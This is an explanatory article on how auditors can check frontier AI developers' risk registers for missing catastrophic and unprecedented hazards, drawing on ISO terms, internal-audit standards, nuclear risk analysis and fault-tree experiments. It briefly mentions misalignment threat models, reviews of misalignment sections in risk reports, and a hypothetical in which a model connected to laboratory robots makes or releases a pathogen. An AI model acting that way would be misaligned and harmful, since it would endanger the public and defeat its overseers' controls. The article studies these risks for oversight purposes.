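# Auditing AI Risk Registers for Missing Catastrophic and Novel Risks

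## What a risk register contains and who audits it

A risk register is an organization's list of what could go wrong. Each entry describes one risk, scores it, names the person responsible for it, lists the measures that reduce it and sets a date for the next review. Banks, hospitals, builders and government departments keep such lists, and their boards use them to decide where to direct money and attention. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to record some risks that few other organizations have faced, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. An auditor of a developer's register has to judge whether the entries are accurate and whether the list covers rare, extreme or unprecedented hazards.

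### The vocabulary of risk

The standard terms come from ISO 31073, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2022; the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) is an identical text. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good, such as a product selling twice as well as planned, or bad. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the ISO definition with that of ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, where risk means the probability and severity of harm to people, and gives Guide 51 priority for frontier AI. The choice affects what a register records. A company that lists threats to its own objectives could enter a pandemic as a lawsuit and a fall in revenue, whereas under the safety definition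 the entry would start with the deaths the pandemic would cause.

Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in software. That ability is a hazard, which means a source of potential harm. A risk source is any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, so the term covers both this hazard and a contractor who is careless with passwords. An event is an occurrence or a change of circumstances, such as a criminal group using prompts to get past the model's safeguards and attacking a power grid. Something expected that doesn't happen, like an alarm that doesn't sound, is also an event. A consequence is the outcome of an event, such as hospitals losing electricity, and ISO notes that consequences can escalate by cascading. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk. One common control at AI companies is a classifier, a program that screens requests and answers and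 blocks the dangerous ones.

Inherent risk is the level of risk before controls are applied, and residual risk is the level that remains afterwards. ISO 31073 defines residual risk but not "inherent risk" or "risk register", which are terms from the working practice of auditors and risk managers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) recommends that auditors focus on the areas with the highest residual risk, after considering the inherent risk and how well the controls work. The difference between the two levels is therefore a claim about the controls, and according to a note in ISO 31073, controls do not always have their intended or assumed effect.

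A case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how such a claim can fail. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article for the news site The Next Web, Constantin (2026) reported that the company's classifiers against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and that Anthropic had since downgraded its February verdict. Any part of the residual risk estimate that relied on the classifiers was unsupported for those exchanges.

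### One entry, field by field

Gomez and colleagues give a short example of a register for a frontier AI developer. It has five entries: a catastrophic cyberattack by outside users of a model, theft by a state of model weights (the model's trained parameters), misuse of an unreleased model by insiders, a capability test that misses a dangerous ability, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The register has columns for a description, a rating, an arrow showing the trend, and the quarter of the last assessment, which is blank for some entries.

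The cyberattack is a catastrophic entry, which means it describes an event of extreme severity, usually with a low or unknown probability. The table below shows how the entry could look with a full set of fields. The description, the rating of 15, the trend, the date of the last assessment and the kinds of control come from Gomez and colleagues. The rest is invented for illustration.

| Field | Contents | What an auditor would ask |
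|---|---|---|
| Description | External misuse of cyber-offensive capabilities enables catastrophic cyberattack | Could two readers take this to mean different things? |
| Hazard | The model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software | Which test established this, and on which model? |
| Event | An attacker gets past the safeguards and disables a power grid | Did anyone consider other pathways? |
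| Consequence | Deaths in hospitals; weeks without an essential service | Does the entry count harm to the public or only loss to the company? |
| Inherent risk | 20 | Who set this, and with what evidence? |
| Controls | Capability tests before release; classifiers; monitoring; incident response; a release decision that weighs cyber risk | Does each control run in practice, on all traffic? |
| Residual risk | 15, rising | Which control accounts for the drop from 20? |
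| Confidence rating | Low; likelihood rests on expert judgement | Did the board see this next to the score? |
| Risk owner | Head of safeguards | Can this person delay a release? |
| Last assessed | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Which models have come out since? |
| Next review | First quarter of 2026, or at once after a near miss | Did the review take place? |

Many organizations score a risk by multiplying a number for likelihood by a number for impact, so a 15 could be a likelihood of 3 times an impact of 5. The register in Gomez and colleagues has no key, however, and its column heading does not make clear whether the rating applies before or after controls. The table above treats it as residual, meaning after controls. An auditor who found the same ambiguity in a live register would have to resolve it first, because a risk that still scores 15 after five controls is much more dangerous than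 one that scores 15 before them.

The confidence rating is separate from the score and shows how strong the evidence for the score is. Without it, readers can't tell a guess from a well-measured figure.

ISO 31073 defines the risk owner as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage the risk. The authority requirement is easy to overlook. A safety lead who must answer for the cyberattack entry but has no say over release dates has accountability without the authority to manage the risk. The illustrative register has no column for an owner, though Gomez and colleagues include an owner in their sample audit finding.

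Dates are the easiest field to check. Three of the five illustrative entries have no date of last assessment, including the CBRN entry, which shares the highest rating on the list and is marked with a rising arrow. In a real register, the missing dates would be an auditor's first finding. The appendix offers teaching examples and doesn't claim to be complete, so the gaps are not a criticism of any company's records. Besides a review date, an entry needs a trigger for unscheduled reviews, such as a new model or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not).

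Unlike the other four entries, the one on capability tests records the failure of a control, in this case the company's own method of measurement. Leaving out such an entry amounts to assuming that every test result is sound.

### The register and three documents that resemble it

AI developers do not generally publish their risk registers, so outsiders learn about the risks a company tracks from other documents, each of which has a different purpose.

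A risk taxonomy is the set of categories an organization uses to sort its risks. It can be a page in a manual or just the headings in the register. It influences what people look for, since a company with headings for biology, cyberattacks and autonomy will tend to assign staff to those subjects. Outsiders see only the categories that appear in the developer's publications.

A frontier safety framework is a public policy in which a developer states which extreme risks it tracks and what it will do at given thresholds. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the policies work from threat models, which are specific ways a model could lead to catastrophe. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks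 and automated AI research. Coverage varies a good deal. Meta's framework had two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's had five, including harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend).

A framework can leave out risks that the register behind it tracks. METR listed cyber operations among the threat models in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 (2026) has rows for two grades of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but no separate row for cyberattacks. Outsiders can't infer from this that Anthropic stopped tracking cyberattacks, because the company describes the policy as covering the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and deals with other obligations elsewhere. An auditor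 with access to the register could quickly check whether cyberattacks are still on it.

Published risk reports and system cards come closest to a register in content. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. It publishes them every three to six months, on a schedule separate from model releases. Under the current policy, each Risk Report covers all publicly deployed models and some that the company uses only internally. It must give the criteria Anthropic used to choose its threat models, the evidence on capabilities, the mitigations in place, the remaining absolute risk and the company's view on whether the benefits justify that risk.

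These contents overlap with the fields of a register, but a Risk Report argues for a conclusion about a short list of risks. In the first one, Anthropic concentrated on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), makes its argument on misalignment in numbered claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". A register would not normally include a claim like this about completeness, even for a single subject such as misalignment.

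Anthropic publishes a redacted version of each Risk Report and commits to disclosing every redaction in it. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body at the company) and at least 200 employees see the full text.

Companies that sell shares to the public publish another list of risks, written for investors. *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, an October 2026 report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, described about 100 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, including biological weapons, manipulative models, chip shortages and local opposition to data centres. The filing warns investors about incidents that could lead to lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and damage to reputation, whether or not anyone is harmed. It is separate from the risk register, although a reader could confuse the two because the filing is long and public.

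### Who checks the register

The risk owner makes the first check, keeping the entry up to date and reporting when a control fails. Owners know the subject best, but they also have the most reason to think their own work adequate. In larger organizations, a team under management called the risk function maintains the register as a whole. It sets the scoring scales, follows up on late reviews and asks owners to defend their scores.

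None of this is yet a risk management audit, which ISO 31073 defines as a systematic, independent and documented process for establishing how far the framework for managing risk is adequate and effective. Inside an organization, this is the job of internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board. Gomez and colleagues trace internal audit to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector. They found plenty of outside testing of particular models at frontier AI developers, but little evidence of assurance over company-wide governance. Assurance here means a statement, backed by evidence and made by someone independent of the work, that a claim holds.

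How much assurance auditors can give depends on what they can access. Organization charts and policies are enough to judge whether a control is well designed, but judging whether it works requires incident records, interviews, logs and test results. Gomez and colleagues distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires sufficient and appropriate evidence, from "limited assurance", which requires less. They also warn against auditors examining controls they recently helped to build, a danger in a field with few specialists.

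Anthropic's procedure for its Risk Reports shows how a developer can divide these roles. Subject experts draft the report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve it. The board and the Trust then receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback. About once a year a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but this check excludes "substantive outcomes". Full external review is compulsory only if a report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. GovAI considers that capability threshold very high in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to request an outside review, according to Anthropic's online version history (2026).

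Outside reviews have taken place without that compulsion, on varying terms. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal text of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The two reviews of the August report covered different subjects, so comparing them cannot show how much the wider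 access contributed to that disagreement.

Access has since become more formal. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian news report, describes an arrangement that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, except for user data, legal material and model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, but it cannot forbid publication. This access puts METR far closer to an auditor's position than reading a finished report would, although it does not oblige METR to examine the risk register.

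Regulators have the least direct access to the register. They can set duties, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, has signatories assign responsibility for assurance over their risk processes. But regulators often see the internal records only after something has gone wrong.

### Auditing a register and testing a model

Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and measuring how far it gets. The result is evidence about one system on one date. The auditor of a register uses that evidence to check whether the register has an entry for the capability, whether the risk score changed after the result came in, whether the owner has reviewed the entry since, and whether the controls operate as the entry describes.

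Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine what a model can do and whether its classifiers withstand attacks. System-level audits cover what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits cover who makes decisions and what information they use. Checking that a register has owners, scores and current dates is mostly governance-level work. It costs comparatively little, and its findings stay valid longer than those of model tests, which new attack methods can overturn within months.

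An audit that checks only a company's documents can miss technical problems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, so an auditor who checked only those documents could have passed it. But investigators found that the company had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them.

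The auditor therefore has to trace entries to the systems they describe. In Gomez and colleagues' method, the auditor starts from the cyberattack entry, maps the pathways by which the attack could happen, breaks a pathway into steps and marks the control points where someone could stop the attack. Each control point becomes a candidate for its own audit. Their sample plan allots 100 days to the capability evaluation, 100 to the classifiers and 80 to incident response.

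A hazard that is missing from the register gets no pathway, no control points and no days in the audit plan. Internal auditors can catch some omissions because they assess the risks themselves before they plan, and they can draw on incident history, near misses and test results as well as management's list. Those records will reveal a missing hazard if it has already caused an incident or near miss, or shown up in a test. But an unprecedented hazard, one that has never caused the harm in question, has no incidents on record, and evaluators seldom test for a capability that nobody suspects.

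Outside reviewers face a similar limit. Under Anthropic's policy, they judge whether a Risk Report has enough information to assess "the identified risks". The report must also include the criteria for choosing threat models, which at least gives reviewers a basis for arguing that one is missing. The residual score doesn't help them find missing risks, because residual risk can contain unidentified risk, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO 31073. An auditor can ask for the evidence behind any entry in a register, but the worst failure may be a risk that nobody entered.

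## What "complete" can mean and whether it can be audited

Nobody can compare a risk register with every danger, so an auditor who calls one complete has to mean complete relative to something else, such as a published list, the results of a search, or a judgement about what a careful company would foresee. A register can pass one of these comparisons and fail another, and readers who see only the word "complete" will probably assume the most demanding one.

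### Four definitions

All four definitions need a stated scope, for example "severe harm to the public from any model the company trains, including models it uses only internally". Without one, a developer can excuse a missing hazard by saying it was never in scope.

| Sense of "complete" | The register has an entry for | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that exists | Every hazard within the scope, known or unknown | Nothing |
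| Reasonably foreseeable | Every hazard that a competent person would have expected, given the knowledge available on a stated date | Expert judgement and evidence of what people knew |
| Reference list | Every applicable item on a named version of a named list | The list |
| Adequate search | Every hazard that a search of a stated standard would have found | The search records and a second search |

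The sense of everything that exists is what a board member is likely to have in mind, and no auditor can confirm it.

Reasonable foreseeability comes from safety engineering. Ziosi and colleagues describe safety risk management as looking for hazards and for "reasonably foreseeable hazardous situations and events". They also find that methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier models are immature and that most organizations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A foreseeability standard also has to settle whose foresight counts, which is harder. People assumed that models which only output text could not carry out projects with many steps, until a program called AutoGPT linked several instances of a language model together in early 2023 to pursue such projects. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that because the risk had been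 speculative, no internal auditor focused on current uses foresaw it or tested for it. Such an auditor might have called AutoGPT unforeseeable, while someone who had speculated about it would have disagreed. The standard has to name the date and the kind of expert before the audit starts, because every hazard that has since caused harm will look foreseeable in hindsight.

A reference list is the easiest thing to compare a register with, and two auditors using the same list should get nearly the same result. Several public AI risk repositories could serve as the list. But a list is limited by what its compilers knew when they finished it, and they had not examined this developer's systems. Ziosi and colleagues repeat Koessler and Schuett's earlier warning that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness where there is no empirical data.

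The word "adequate" in the search standard is undefined until someone specifies who should search, with which methods and records, for how long, and when they may stop. The standard covers what such a search *would* have found, so a company that never searched can still fail it.

### A register with one entry

Suppose a developer's register has a single entry, "something terrible happens". Every catastrophe is something terrible, so the entry logically covers every existing hazard, every foreseeable hazard and every item on any list of hazards. But it is useless, because nobody can test for it, choose a control for it or tell whether it has become more likely.

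Any claim of completeness therefore needs a rule about detail as well as scope. One workable rule is that two hazards may share an entry only if the same evidence, controls and owner serve for both. A model that helps an amateur culture a virus and a model that finds flaws in power-grid software would need separate entries, because the biologists who assess the first know little about the second. Some borderline cases would still be open to dispute under this rule, but a single entry could not cover every hazard.

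The rule also affects any count of hazards. An author can list "cyberattack" as one entry or divide it into forty, so a claim that a register covers 90% of known hazards means little unless the register and the list of known hazards use the same level of detail.

A catch-all entry is still useful alongside specific ones. Engineers who draw a tree of a failure's possible causes often add a branch for "all other problems" so that the probabilities can add up to one. In a register, such an entry lets the company record how much risk it thinks lies outside its list and which general measures, such as releasing a model in stages, would help against a hazard nobody has named.

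### Two identical registers

Two developers with similar models could have identical registers of 50 entries. The first might have copied its entries from a public list in an afternoon, while the second spent three months examining its own models, interviewing staff and working through possible failures, and happened to arrive at the same 50.

The two registers are equally complete under all four definitions, because the definitions concern which entries a register contains, and the entries are the same. But the second developer's records give an auditor some reason to believe that an adequate search would not have found much more. The first developer has no such records, and if its list is just as good, it got there by luck.

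When something changes, for example if both companies give their models access to bank accounts, the developer that searches for hazards has a way to notice the new ones, while the developer that copies a list has to wait until somebody updates it.

Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine the process as well as the product. They compare AI with pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where the final result alone can't show whether something is safe and effective. Similarly, a register alone can't show whether it is complete. Ziosi and colleagues say that a register should document the scope and assumptions behind the search, the methods used to identify risks, and the changes between versions, as well as the risks themselves. If those fields are empty, an auditor can't tell the two developers apart.

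### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could say that all of this avoids the real difficulty. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody has a list of all the hazards of frontier AI.
2. A hazard that a company leaves off its register leaves no record.
3. To give assurance of completeness, an auditor needs either a full list to compare the register with or a record of what is missing.
4. So no auditor can give assurance that a register is complete.

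If "complete" means containing every hazard that exists, an auditor cannot verify that a register is complete, because there is no universal list to compare it with, and the auditor should say so in writing. The other definitions don't require a universal list. An auditor can compare the register with a particular list, or with what informed people knew in March.

Risks omitted from a register often leave a record in the many other documents a company produces. An auditor also doesn't need a full list of risks or a record of the gap, because they can repeat the search for risks and see what it finds. If the second search finds nothing new, the auditor can be more confident that the register is complete, but not certain.

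### Starting outside the books

Financial auditors have long had an answer to the problem of missing entries. A company that owes a supplier $2 million and leaves the debt out of its accounts looks healthier than it is. Checking each debt listed in the accounts, however carefully, will not reveal the missing one.

Auditors who look for unrecorded liabilities start with evidence from outside the ledger. They look at payments the company made in the weeks after year-end and check when it received the goods. They also go through delivery records and unpaid invoices, request statements from suppliers (including those the company supposedly owes nothing), read the board's minutes and write to the company's lawyers about pending claims. They then trace each item to the ledger to see whether any debts are missing, because checking the ledger's entries against the evidence shows only whether the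 recorded debts are real.

The auditor of a risk register can work in the same direction. The auditor picks 30 items from incident logs, test reports, researchers' memos and the list of tools that models may use, and looks for the register entry that covers each one, instead of picking ten entries and asking for evidence to support them. Spending records are also a good source. If a developer pays a team to screen requests about nerve agents but has no entry for chemical weapons, somebody in the company has recognized a hazard that the register lacks.

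The comparison with debts is limited because an unprecedented hazard has no creditor who will eventually ask for the money. The only trace of it may be a speculative paper or a worried message from an engineer. Auditors can read those too, but they will have to decide which speculation deserves an entry. The sceptic is right that auditors cannot trace a hazard nobody has thought of.

### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear risk analysis

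Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often a reactor could suffer a serious accident, by modelling the chains of failures that would lead to one. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how complete the model's list of failures is. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines "completeness uncertainty" as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model does not account for. It distinguishes this from uncertainty about the numbers in the model and about the choice of model, and divides it into known contributors that analysts left out and contributors they don't know about.

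Analysts leave out known contributors to risk for several reasons. A plant may have no model of earthquakes or of accidents during shutdown. Analysts may lack a method, as they often do for the effects of ageing equipment or poor organization. Or they may believe that a contributor, such as a fire started by an earthquake, is too small to justify the work.

The plant operator then has three options. It can extend the model, change its proposal so that the missing part no longer matters, or show by a screening analysis that the missing part is insignificant. Some screening needs no arithmetic. For example, an avalanche cannot hit a plant in the middle of a desert. When screening does need arithmetic, the most cautious form is a bounding analysis, which combines the worst credible outcome with an upper limit on how often it could happen. For example, an operator that has not modelled floods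 in one building could assume that floods occur at the highest plausible frequency, that every flood destroys all the equipment there, and that the drains do not help. If the resulting risk estimate is still tiny compared with the limit for the decision, the operator can leave the floods out and document why.

Some of the NRC's restrictions would be useful in an audit of an AI developer. An operator can't exclude a hazard just because the plant meets its design requirements, since a plant that meets them may still face a significant risk. It also can't assume at the outset that staff will step in and recover the situation. A developer would make the same two mistakes if it dropped a hazard because its AI model had passed the company's own release policy, or because it was sure the monitoring team would notice. The NRC's staff also review the screening, and will probably reject an application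 that leaves out a necessary part of the risk model without adequate justification.

Bounding works less well for catastrophic AI hazards. An upper limit on the damage may not help if the worst credible outcome is the death of most people, and an unprecedented hazard has no record from which to derive a maximum frequency. The guidance defines a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis, but experts disagree about which AI outcomes meet that definition. Bounding could therefore screen out few catastrophic hazards, which is a good reason to keep them on the register until someone has the evidence to remove them.

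All of this applies only to known omissions. Drouin and colleagues say that bounding cannot deal with unknown contributors. For those, they use other methods such as safety margins, and they also recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action after the decision. A plant whose estimated risk is a tenth of the limit has some margin for things the analysts missed, but nobody can say whether it is enough.

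An auditor of an AI risk register can at least use the same division. The company should list the hazards it has considered and left out, with a reason for each, and separately state what protection it has against hazards it hasn't considered. The auditor can then check the reason for each known exclusion.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Capture-recapture can estimate how many hazards a search missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

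Suppose two teams search for hazards independently. Team A finds 40 and team B finds 30, and 20 hazards appear on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards. To estimate the total, treat team B's list as a test of team A. Of the 30 hazards that B found, A also found 20, or two thirds. If A is equally good at finding hazards in general, its 40 are two thirds of the total:

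N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The estimate is 60 hazards, of which about ten are missing from both lists. Its standard error from chance alone is between five and six, so even under ideal conditions the number missing could easily be five or fifteen.

The formula is accurate only if the second team is no more likely to find a hazard the first team found than any other hazard. With real teams it nearly always is more likely, because some hazards are obvious to everybody and others are obscure to everybody. Suppose there are 100 hazards, half obvious and half obscure, and two teams each find 60% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each team finds 35 hazards. On average they share 18.5, nearly all of them obvious, so the formula gives a total of about 66. This underestimate occurs even if the teams never speak to each other, because the same hazards are hard for both to find.

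The estimate is even less accurate when there are hazards that neither team can find. If the first example had 40 more hazards that both teams were certain to miss, perhaps because they involve a kind of model that doesn't exist yet, team A would still find 40, team B would still find 30, and the overlap would still be 20. The estimate would stay at 60, although the true total would be 100. The two lists would be the same even if there were 4,000 of these hazards. Both teams are most likely to miss unprecedented hazards, because no incident has drawn attention to them and the teams have probably read the same papers about other hazards.

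Similar teams tend to find the same hazards, which lowers the estimate. If A and B had trained at the same company and used the same taxonomy, they might have shared 28 hazards instead of 20. The estimate would then be about 43, with 42 already found, and the register would look almost finished. A developer that wanted a good result could get one by choosing a second team much like the first. Teams with different specialities, such as virologists and network engineers, will find few of the same hazards, which pushes the estimate up, possibly far above the true number.

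The estimate also depends on which entries the auditor counts as matches. If the auditor rejects four of the 20 matches as doubtful, the estimate rises from 60 to 75. The formula also counts every hazard equally, so an auditor can't use it to learn whether the missing ten are all minor or include one that could kill millions.

The method is still useful, mainly for showing that a register is incomplete. When the two teams are similar, the usual errors make the estimated gap look too small, so a large gap is good evidence that hazards are missing, but a small gap is weak evidence that few are. The second search may also be more useful than the estimate, since in the example it found ten hazards that the first team had missed.

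### What people notice when branches are missing

Companies often check a register by asking experienced people whether it looks complete. Experiments on fault trees suggest that this check is weak. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and divides its possible causes into branches, much as a register's headings divide risks.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a fault tree for an ordinary failure, a car that will not start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". The participants included students and experienced garage mechanics. One group of mechanics saw the full tree, imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start, and divided the cases among the branches. Another group did the same using a tree with three branches removed.

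The causes on the missing branches were still possible, so the second group should have moved all of those cases to "all other problems". For illustration, if readers of the full tree assigned 40 cases to the three branches and 5 to "all other problems", readers of the pruned tree should assign 45 to "all other problems". In the experiment, the mechanics' figure rose by only about half as much as it should have, which would make it 25 in this illustration. People who were not mechanics did much worse. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that both students and mechanics were insensitive to what the tree left out.

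In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people don't adjust fully for missing branches. The first was availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who read a branch called "fuel system" think of fuel problems, and without an ignition branch they think of fewer ignition problems. The other two were ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to and trust in a tree because it looks credible. Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad threat to people's estimates and that ambiguity could add to it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

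Fischhoff and colleagues compared one group's judgements with another's, so they could show that the judgements were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the real causes of breakdowns. Some of the gap may come from overestimating the listed branches, because people tend to give a category more weight when they see it divided into parts. The participants were also estimating frequencies for a familiar machine, while a reviewer of an AI register has to name hazards that may never have occurred. The mechanics had presumably seen flat batteries and bad ignitions many times, and still did not fully allow for the missing branches. Reviewers seem unlikely to do better with hazards they have never seen, though the car experiments didn't test this.

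Before seeing the register, reviewers should list the hazards they expect it to contain, because its headings will influence what they think of afterwards. For the same reason, a committee's approval of the finished register is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

### Do developers claim to know too much?

In the 2025 essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer accuse AI developers of treating short lists of risks as if they covered the whole danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as an extreme danger, published the essay, but the three speak for themselves and not for the institute. They examined frontier safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They used only the published policies, so they can't show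 what the companies' internal registers contained.

Collman and colleagues compare frontier development to crossing a minefield. A company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones it can't yet detect. They found that most frameworks attempted the first task, some did a little about the second, and the third was largely absent. Google DeepMind based its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Meta counted a catastrophic outcome as plausible only if there was a causal pathway to it and a scenario that Meta could simulate. Collman and colleagues concede that failing to find a pathway is some evidence that none exists, but they say it is far from proof.

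Their best example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy, in which the company committed to making a compelling case that none of the threat models it wasn't evaluating posed a substantial risk. The same policy left very persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand that ability well enough. A poorly understood risk can still be large, and Collman and colleagues argue that only an estimate of the risk would justify leaving it out.

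They also point out that the wording leaves a gap, because the unexamined threats might be substantial together even if no single one is. Twenty independent threats with a probability of 0.5% each give a nearly 10% chance that at least one will happen.

As a remedy, they propose that developers publish estimates of total risk before and after safeguards, including the risk from pathways nobody has anticipated. They suggest that even a rough estimate, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe through unanticipated pathways, would be an improvement, because a 20% chance and a 0.2% chance would justify very different decisions. They answer the objection that critics would attack any such figure by saying that this is largely the purpose, since publishing a number lets people argue with it.

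A stronger objection is that nobody could check the figure. A company that writes 5% for unanticipated pathways has no past cases to count and no test to run, and an auditor would have no grounds for preferring 5% to 0.5%. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people underestimate whatever is missing from a list, so the figure would probably be too low, yet it would look more scientific than an admission of ignorance. Collman and colleagues hold up nuclear power as one of the mature industries to learn from, and the NRC guidance there uses safety margins and monitoring against unknown contributors instead of such a guess. A developer could argue that it does the same when it releases models in stages, secures their weights and watches for misuse, since those measures can help against hazards that nobody has listed.

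This objection shows that the number wouldn't be a measurement, but it does less to defend the frameworks. A safety margin is the distance between an estimate and a limit, and the NRC's reviewers have both. Collman and colleagues found that none of the five frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept, so a developer can't show that it has any margin. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they criticized, and its Risk Reports must now state the absolute risk that remains. An auditor can check whether a company wrote down a guess about unknown hazards, who made it, and whether a higher figure would have stopped a release, but can't certify the guess itself.

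## What audit standards and AI rules ask about risk identification

An auditor who says a hazard is missing from a register has to name the standard that called for an entry. Otherwise the company can dismiss the finding as one person's opinion. Several documents could supply the standard, but most only call for a process for identifying risks, and a company with such a process can still miss a catastrophic risk.

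Suppose a developer connects its model to the robots in a biology laboratory so the model can plan experiments and run them overnight. Its risk register has an entry for customers who ask the model how to make a pathogen, but none for the model itself making or releasing one. Whether an auditor has to look for this gap depends on which document they work from.

### The internal auditor's own list of risks

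The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets out the professional rules for internal auditors in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The IIA uses "must" for unconditional requirements and "should" for practices it prefers but does not require.

The chief audit executive, who runs the audit function, must understand how the organization identifies and assesses significant risks, document a risk assessment at least once a year, and base the audit plan on it. The advice closest to a search for missing risks is a recommendation, not a requirement. Auditors should "independently review and validate the key risks" in the company's own system, so they start from the risks that management has already found. Two other recommendations would help more, though they are also optional. The chief audit executive should have a process for finding new and emerging risks, and auditors should rely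 on management's risk information only after concluding that its risk management works.

Auditors have a firmer duty within a single audit, where they must identify the potentially significant risks to the objectives of the activity they are reviewing. If the laboratory project is in the audit plan, they must draw up their own list of its risks, which they can then compare with the register.

That duty also has gaps. It refers to the activity's objectives, so if management's only objective is to run more experiments each week, a released pathogen counts as an interruption to the work. And if an earlier audit identified the relevant risks, the auditors need only review and update the old assessment, which may have the same omission.

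The IIA also names four areas of risk that the chief audit executive must understand: the reliability of information, the effectiveness of operations, the safeguarding of assets, and compliance with laws. Harm to the public is not one of them, but the IIA counts the public among an organization's possible stakeholders and lists harm to stakeholders among the results of taking too much risk. An auditor at an AI developer could use those passages to justify examining the risk of deaths outside the company, but would have to make that argument themselves.

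Some of the IIA's suggestions for saving work could make omissions harder to find. One is an assurance map, a table that matches each risk with the teams that check it. The map shows which of the listed risks nobody checks, but it can't show risks missing from the list. Another suggestion is that auditors share one risk register with other assurance teams, such as risk management. This avoids duplication, but auditors who adopt the shared register no longer have a second list to compare it with.

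### COSO and ISO

Internal auditors often turn for criteria to the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which the IIA and four accounting and finance associations sponsor. COSO (2017) updated its framework for enterprise risk management (managing all of an organization's risks together), partly because new risks had emerged since the 2004 edition. Under its principles, an organization identifies the risks that affect its strategy and business objectives, assesses their severity, prioritizes them, chooses responses and develops a "portfolio view" of its risks as a whole.

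Because identification comes before scoring, a low likelihood justifies ranking a risk low but not leaving it out. The portfolio view can also expose dangers that no single entry shows. If one classifier is the main control for biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, each entry may look tolerable alone, although one failure would expose the company to all three. But a portfolio view combines only identified risks, so it would not include the missing laboratory hazard.

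Under another principle, the organization assesses changes that could substantially affect its strategy and objectives. Connecting a model to laboratory robots is arguably such a change, so an auditor could criticize a developer that never reviewed it. But the principles don't specify how thorough the review should be, and like the IIA's duty for single audits, they refer to the organization's own objectives.

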